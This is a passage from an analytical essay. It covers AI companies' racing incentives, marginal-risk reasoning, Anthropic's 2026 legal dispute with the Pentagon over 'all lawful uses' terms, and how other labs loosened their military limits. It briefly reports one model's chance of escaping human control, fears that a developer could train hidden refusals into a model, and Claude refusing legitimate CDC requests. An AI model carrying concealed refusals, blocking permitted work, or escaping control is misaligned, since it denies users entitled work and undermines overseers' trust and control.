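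As in the reputation argument, only the companies' own losses count here, so a disaster that left them in business would not slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies also counted the losses to society.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion about information, but the two results are compatible. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can only use information about a close rival to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other over time, so openness lets them catch cheating early. Real companies seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, which makes secrecy about unreleased models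 a problem for any agreement.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much harm racing does. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies share the danger of a catastrophe, but each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
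|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| One common rule for all | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers are illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the strength of the competition so that three companies would race at that speed. The comparison between racing and the common rule is still informative. The rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's losses, so the comparison shows that the companies in the model go far too fast even for their own interests. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so risk falls much less than under a common rule.

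### "If we stop, someone worse takes over"

Companies often defend a dangerous sale, or their participation in the AI race, by saying that a less careful rival would replace them. Models with identical competitors can't test this claim. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes that both players learn about safety at the same rate, and leaves the case where one invests more in safety to later work.

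Suppose a company refuses a harmful sale, and a rival makes it instead with probability *t*, causing *k* times as much harm, perhaps because its safeguards are weaker. Refusing raises the expected harm only if *t* × *k* is greater than 1. If the rival is 90% likely to step in and would do 20% more harm, the product is 1.08, so refusing raises the expected harm by 8%. If the chance is only 70%, the product is 0.84, and refusing cuts the expected harm by 16%. Showing that a rival would probably make the sale, or that it would do more harm, is therefore not enough to show that refusing makes things worse.

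The claim needs more support when a company uses it to justify staying in the race at all. The company must remain more careful than its rivals while under the same pressures, and its good influence must outweigh the speed it adds to the race. In Gan's model, adding a third company identical to the other two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. A careful company may therefore make a race more dangerous by joining it, and does good overall only if its influence more than offsets that added danger.

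Almost any company can use the argument, because each can name a rival it considers worse. American companies can name China, and Amodei writes that not building the technology may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A Chinese company could say the same about the Americans. Companies are also poor judges of who is worse, since they know their own safeguards better than anyone else's and have a motive to rate them highly. Each company that stays in the race also gives the others another reason to stay. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies take into account the risky models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will.

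Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, blames AI companies for the race they say they are trapped in. He told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This suggests judging a company's sincerity by its lobbying. If it races only because its rivals do, it should lobby for rules that bind every company, even when those rules would cost it money. Anthropic used similar reasoning about rivals when it narrowed its promise to delay.

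### How small shares add up to a large risk

Companies also consider their rivals when they assess risk. They look at a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, rather than at how dangerous it is overall. This is often sensible. If a free model already answers a question, a company that blocks the same answer annoys honest users and stops hardly anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends this approach for models with published weights, but concedes that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

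*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparing their models' risk with that of competitors' models. A company whose framework allows this comparison might weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, reasoning that total risk would hardly change. To know that, it would have to measure the rival's capabilities and safeguards accurately, and companies struggle to measure even their own.

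Total risk may rise even if the measurements are right. Misuse stays the same only if criminals already know about the rival's weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents could increase even if misuse did not. If a chatbot sometimes harms vulnerable users, a second company that drops its safeguards exposes its own users too. Williams and colleagues add that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double that chance.

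Most of a danger can also go uncounted when each company considers only its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what others already pose. In reply to critics, the blog post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. Together they make one 99.2% likely, but any two of them would already make it 96% likely, so each can correctly say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. The three shares add up to less than 10 of the 99.2 points.

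Small additions to risk can also build up over time. Suppose five companies each release two models a year, and each accepts any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. The ten releases could multiply the total risk by 2.6 in one year and by 6.7 in two, while every company truthfully reports that it stayed within its limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth when existing models serve as the baseline. A developer can't recall published weights, so a dangerous model may stay in the baseline for good.

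Measuring risk against a fixed baseline would show how the total grows. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline fixed at the technology of, say, 2023 with one that includes the riskiest AI models now available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use, and the paper recommends that they state their baseline and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. It would still be unclear who would have to cut back, since each company could say that its own share was small.

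Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even without working at that mine. In some jurisdictions, a court would hold all five owners liable.

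## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

A company that holds back in a race loses ground to its rivals. In Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the customer itself had the power to punish the company. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, and the two sides mostly agree on the events it describes.

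### The contract and its two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then the department was using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no human involved.

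These two limits were only a written policy. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department insisted on an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. After that, Michael could not give Anthropic its two exceptions without departing from Hegseth's policy.

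### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he could choose from many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

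On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that already relied on it six months to stop. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

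On March 2, the next working day, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September.

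The government soon retreated from Hegseth's wider ban. Its lawyers told Lin that military contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They later conceded that no law authorised the ban on all commercial activity.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic had a different reason for each exclusion. It objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he said that today's models are too error-prone to control such weapons and that their mistakes could kill American troops as well as civilians. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how its models fail, so its judgement on this point deserves some weight.

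Anthropic's objection to surveillance concerned what the law allows. US agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Analysts could not have combined those scattered records into a detailed picture of every citizen's life, but AI might. A contract that allows every lawful use would therefore permit surveillance that legislators never had to consider because it was impossible when they wrote the law. Anthropic's surveillance exclusion covered only Americans, and the company was willing to support lawful intelligence work abroad.

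### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument was that Anthropic should not decide how the military uses Claude. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can rewrite surveillance law, but neither can remove Anthropic's board. If the law is out of date, a supplier that writes its own version into a contract is making public policy without a mandate. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, so it was defending its right to decide rather than any particular plan.

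Anthropic replied that it wanted no say over military operations and would help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. This is a good answer as long as other suppliers exist, because the government can then use another company's model as it likes. The answer would be much weaker if only one company made a good enough model, since that company's refusal would in effect decide what the military could do.

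The second argument was that a supplier that can alter its model is itself a risk. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He was partly reacting to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

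The evidence in court did not support the fear of a remote shutdown. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic, which trains each version of the model, could train the next one to include refusals that the department's testers fail to notice. Lawfare describes this as a worry that undisclosed guardrails would impose the company's private morality and put soldiers and civilians at risk. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon, argues that a mission-critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

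This version is stronger because a limit trained into a model is harder to inspect than a contract clause. The government had already had trouble with such a limit in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

However, the argument applies to every AI company. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model, and signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have stopped a company that intended sabotage. The department also tests each new version and decides when to install it. Anthropic differed from other companies in that the department no longer trusted it. But openly refusing some lawful uses is weak evidence that a company would secretly build the same refusals into its model,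 because a company planning to do that would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, passed as part of the 2011 defence authorisation act | Section 4713 of Title 41, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
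| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: suspended the government's actions | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

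#### The California ruling

Lin's most important finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. She first asked whether Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. She drew much of her answer from Michael's memo, in which he had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

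Lin then asked whether the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without going public. The government said it would have, but she was not persuaded. The two exclusions had been in place throughout the relationship, and nobody had called them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation only after the press had reported the dispute, and he carried out the threat the day after Amodei's public statement. Officials also had not treated Anthropic like a saboteur. Michael was still negotiating after the designation, and by April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

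The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the department had broken the law it relied on. That law, Section 3252, is about hidden sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The department gave the company no chance to respond beforehand, and its records didn't show that it had considered milder measures. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should assess the risk, but Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, made the assessment.

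One milder measure was to stop buying Claude. Lin stressed that the department was free to do this, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have obliged the department to keep it as a supplier.

#### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, MeriTalk reported. It also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to Jones Walker, a law firm.

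That question was central to the September ruling. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training. Anthropic cannot change a model once it is installed, but that did not help its case, because the department needs new versions and can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Katsas also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

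The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety as free speech, but found that the department had acted instead because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had been able to respond later. Hegseth rejected that response on June 3.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" must involve deceit because it appears in the statute alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Bot Mutiny also reports her warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

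#### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk without contradicting each other, because the 2018 law defines that risk more broadly than the law Lin applied. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But on speech, the two courts considered the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive.

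The appeals court's explanation accounts well for why the department stopped using Claude, which it could no longer buy on the terms it wanted. Lin's explanation, that Hegseth wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, better fits his attempt to stop everyone else, even boot-makers, from dealing with the company.

For other AI companies, the September ruling is the more worrying of the two. It leaves them free to campaign for regulation, but it lets the Pentagon exclude a company for refusing a contract term, and restraint requires such refusals. The ruling also left Claude barred from the Pentagon's own systems under the second designation, although Lin had struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

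On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- The ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive.
- Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress requires and justified this with one sentence about urgency.
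- An American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do.
- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's public attacks on the company's "ideology".

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. When Morse wrote on November 20, the request was still pending and the two sides had not settled.

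### Were the summer export controls connected?

On June 12 the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review. Commerce lifted the requirement on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

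The known facts suggest that Commerce made its decision separately from the Pentagon. It acted under export rules shortly after Anthropic released the two models, and its order concerned who could use them rather than what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon's designation stayed in place when Commerce withdrew the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The Pentagon therefore had no formal part in the decision, although the two departments may have been in contact informally. Even if the timing was a coincidence, two departments had now restricted Anthropic's business within four months, each citing national security.

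### How a buyer's pressure differs from a rival's

When a rival undercuts a cautious company, the company loses the sale. A government can take away much more than its own business. If it imposes a penalty *P* for refusing, that penalty is added to *G*, the profit from the risky use, in the reputation formula, and refusing pays only when

*G* + *P* < *q* × *R* / *r*

In the earlier example of a $100 million contract with an expected loss of $500 million, a company would do better to accept if the penalty for refusing exceeded $400 million. The penalty also need not be proportional to the contract's value. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told Lin that the government's measures, if fully enforced, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

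Anthropic refused after Hegseth had told Amodei in person what the penalty would be, and no law required it to refuse. This makes the refusal one of the strongest examples of restraint by any AI company, but its scope was narrow. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions under pressure from the Pentagon, and it kept only the two it cared about most. The direct benefit to the public is also uncertain, because the Pentagon said it planned neither of the uses they prohibited, Anthropic could not have detected a breach, and OpenAI was ready to take its place.

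The two kinds of pressure also reinforce each other. Hegseth could drop Claude because other companies would sell to him. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would have weakened his position, but the government would still have had the power to compel or exclude them. The Defense Production Act, which he also threatened to use, is designed for cases where the government needs a particular company's product.

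Lin's findings offer some support for the idea that a company in Anthropic's position could avoid punishment by refusing quietly. She thought the government would probably have made a private deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. On the appeals court's account, refusing quietly would not have helped, because the refusal alone was reason enough.

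## How have other companies' limits on military and surveillance work fared?

Anthropic kept two narrow limits on military work and lost its place on the Pentagon's systems. Google, OpenAI and Meta had published broader limits, but all three dropped or loosened them before Hegseth made any demands.

### Three bans and how they ended

In 2018 Google was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After staff protested, Google let the contract lapse and published principles for its AI work. It promised not to build weapons or other technology meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

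Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the Pentagon's Maven programme, which has since grown to $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

Google withdrew both promises on February 4, 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, it committed to "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to check that the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles had contained similar language alongside the two bans, so Google added little to replace them. It attributed the change to a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which it thought democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch called this backtracking in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025).

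OpenAI had dropped its explicit ban on military use a year earlier. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare", as Biddle (2024) reported in *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT*. The new version had a rule not to "harm yourself or others" and still mentioned weapons development, but not the military. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted principles that were "both easy to remember and apply", according to The Decoder, but would not comment on whether the ban on harming others ruled out military use in general. A wish for simpler rules doesn't explain why OpenAI removed the reference to the military in particular. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, noted that the narrower rule could open up the lucrative defence market.

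Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and its terms prohibited using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". On November 4, 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin could use Llama, though Meta kept the ban for most other users. Clegg argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot on an older version of Llama. Meta's ban had kept out law-abiding American contractors but had not stopped the Chinese researchers, because Meta could not take back the weights it had published.

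In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI could hardly have accepted one under its old policy.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI began negotiating to put its models on classified networks on Wednesday, February 25, 2026, and signed that Friday, the day of Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, later admitted this was too fast. Neither side has published the full contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses and lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic had refused to give up the first two.

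The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic would not permit. It bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Existing rules require little human control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the department's own directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department can also rewrite that directive. The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that existing rules reserve for a human.

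The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied even this ban to existing law. Transformer objected in *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* that almost any constraint would make monitoring acceptable under this wording. It also doubted that the clause covers the purchased data that worried Anthropic. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department, told Congress in 2021 that it buys phone location data in bulk.

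OpenAI narrowed this gap with an amendment on March 2. Under the new wording, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its models, but the contract language it published does not include that promise.

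Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told reporters for The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that he did not believe the exclusion of intelligence agencies was in the contract at all. Carson co-founded a political group that receives some of its money from Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral critic. He did give OpenAI credit for the clause on purchased data, which he said goes beyond current law. But in comments that Mowshowitz collected, he also explained how a determined Pentagon lawyer might get around it:

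- The contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which treats surveillance as the interception of communications. A search of purchased records might therefore not count.
- "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that continues over time. A single question, such as who was carrying a Samsung phone near a certain street on a certain day, might be neither.

OpenAI says the contract also fixes the rules on weapons and surveillance as they stood at signing, so that later changes in the law could not loosen its limits. The published text only weakly supports this. It dates the weapons directive only in a sentence about testing, and it lists the surveillance laws without any wording that would exclude later changes. Mowshowitz reports that almost every legal opinion he saw disagreed with OpenAI.

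### How Anthropic's terms differed

Anthropic wanted bans that would apply even where the law allowed the use. The talks broke down mainly over purchased data, according to press reports that Transformer cites. Anthropic would let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on bulk commercial data about Americans. Michael wanted Anthropic to allow that use. The Pentagon's assurance that it planned no mass surveillance is less comforting because the Pentagon and its critics meant different things by "surveillance."

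On weapons, the department offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's lawyers thought that phrase would let the department escape the limit whenever it liked.

| | OpenAI's contract, as amended | What Anthropic sought | Which goes beyond existing law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Not where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Never without a human involved | Anthropic's |
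| Purchased data on Americans | No deliberate tracking or monitoring | No bulk analysis | Anthropic's, and probably OpenAI's |
| Intelligence agencies | Excluded without a new agreement, according to OpenAI | NSA allowed to use FISA material | OpenAI's, if it is binding |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Not where rules already require human approval | No separate limit | Neither |
| Where the model runs | In the cloud only | Thought this made no difference | OpenAI's |

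OpenAI's terms are clearly weaker on weapons and may be stricter on intelligence agencies. The Pentagon gave OpenAI terms on purchased data close to those it had refused Anthropic a few days earlier. If the department could accept those terms, it is less likely to have punished Anthropic only over contract language, and Lin's finding of retaliation is more plausible.

### Filters instead of promises

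OpenAI argues that its real protection is technical. It runs the models in the cloud behind its own filters, which it can update, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the department. The company says it can therefore check for itself whether anyone has crossed a red line, while a supplier that relies on a usage policy has to trust what the customer tells it.

That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement as Lin described it, with Anthropic unable to see what the department asked Claude to do. But Mowshowitz, who relies partly on private sources, writes that Anthropic had its own filters and engineers who could monitor requests. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but Lin had evidence from both sides.

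OpenAI also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That would keep its models off a drone, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to the drone, at least while the drone stayed connected.

OpenAI's filters protect a red line only if the company is allowed to block lawful requests. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted by Transformer, asked which part of the contract would prevail if the filters blocked one. Nobody has published the contract wording needed to answer her question. The September appeals ruling makes it more urgent, because Judge Katsas treated Claude's built-in refusals as a reason for the Pentagon to worry about Anthropic. An OpenAI filter that blocked a lawful request during an operation would raise the same worry.

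The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to one of the documents that The Intercept obtained in a freedom-of-information lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the clause. But none of the documents is marked as a draft, and a government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, the company turned down a customer's request to weaken its safeguards, which is a small example of restraint that held.

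The same lawsuit produced an amendment dated February 27 with a section headed "System Oversight", which the government had blacked out completely. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI. But the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one.

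### What the other suppliers accepted

xAI agreed to the "all lawful uses" standard before OpenAI did. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the deal on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. He therefore already had at least one replacement for Claude under contract, although xAI's model was not yet running on the classified networks.

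The companies also differed over a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that turns spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. OpenAI offered to help translate the commands but not to control drones or select targets, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Google pulled out on February 11. It told the government it lacked the resources, but internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. Google gave up a chance at the prize and the government did not punish it, which fits Lin's suggestion that a quiet refusal is safer than a public one. But because Google cited a lack of resources, other companies can't use its stated reason as a precedent for their own refusals.

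Google signed its own classified deal on April 27, over the objections of hundreds of employees. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company had amended its Pentagon contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), but Google has not published the terms. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cites a single anonymous source for the report that the deal allows "any lawful government purpose", and describes the deal as having no exceptions for surveillance or weapons.

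According to a fuller account in Tom's Hardware, the contract does say that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it requires Google to help change its filters when the government asks. If that is accurate, Google accepted a weaker position than OpenAI says it has. The Pentagon could remove the technical safeguard, and the word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon the same room for interpretation that Anthropic's lawyers had objected to.

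On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some had not finished negotiating the details, and the department did not disclose what it was paying. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

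That is sensible for a buyer, but it also means that no single supplier can gain much by holding out. Warren cited press reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way. In July she asked Hegseth for the full terms, including whether all eight companies had signed the same ones, and complained that the department had given Congress almost no details. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft or Amazon, for example, kept any limits of its own.

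### Two refusals that held

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported a month earlier that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had reviewed its own business records, without reading the customer's data, and had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report.

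Microsoft did not say how much revenue it lost, but the loss was probably small for a company of its size, because it kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved its data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, so the effect on the surveillance may also have been small. The case fits the reputation argument well, because Microsoft enforced its rule after journalists had traced the harm to its servers and might never have done so otherwise.

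Anthropic gave up more when it tightened its ban on Chinese customers in the same month. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic stopped this by excluding any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it does not serve. It argued that the Chinese government could compel such businesses to share data or help its intelligence services. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so the loss came to several per cent of sales. It was probably more than the Pentagon contract would have brought in each year.

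No American law required Anthropic to impose the ban, and the company has kept it. Its motives were partly commercial, because it worried that Chinese developers would use Claude's answers to train competing models. Chinese companies could turn to domestic models, which limits what the ban achieved.

In both cases the company refused a foreign customer. Microsoft did not have to fear that the Israeli government would issue a designation cutting it off from American buyers, and Anthropic's ban was popular in Washington. The penalty for refusing, *P* in the formula, was small for Microsoft and may have been negative for Anthropic, since the ban could earn it some goodwill.

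### Why the limits loosened

The common explanations are pressure from rivals, the money in defence contracts, the politics of the Trump administration, and growing fear of China. The dates help to distinguish between them.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on military use |
| November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US defence agencies |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledges on weapons and surveillance |
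| January 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language in AI contracts |
| February 2026 | xAI and OpenAI accept "all lawful uses" clauses |
| April 2026 | Google reportedly accepts a similar clause |

Politics explains the 2026 contracts better than it explains the lifted bans. OpenAI changed its policy while Joe Biden was still president, and Meta changed its policy the day before Trump won the 2024 election. But xAI, OpenAI and Google all accepted the broad permission within four months of Hegseth's order, and OpenAI and Google did so after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI says it signed partly to calm the dispute between the government and AI companies.

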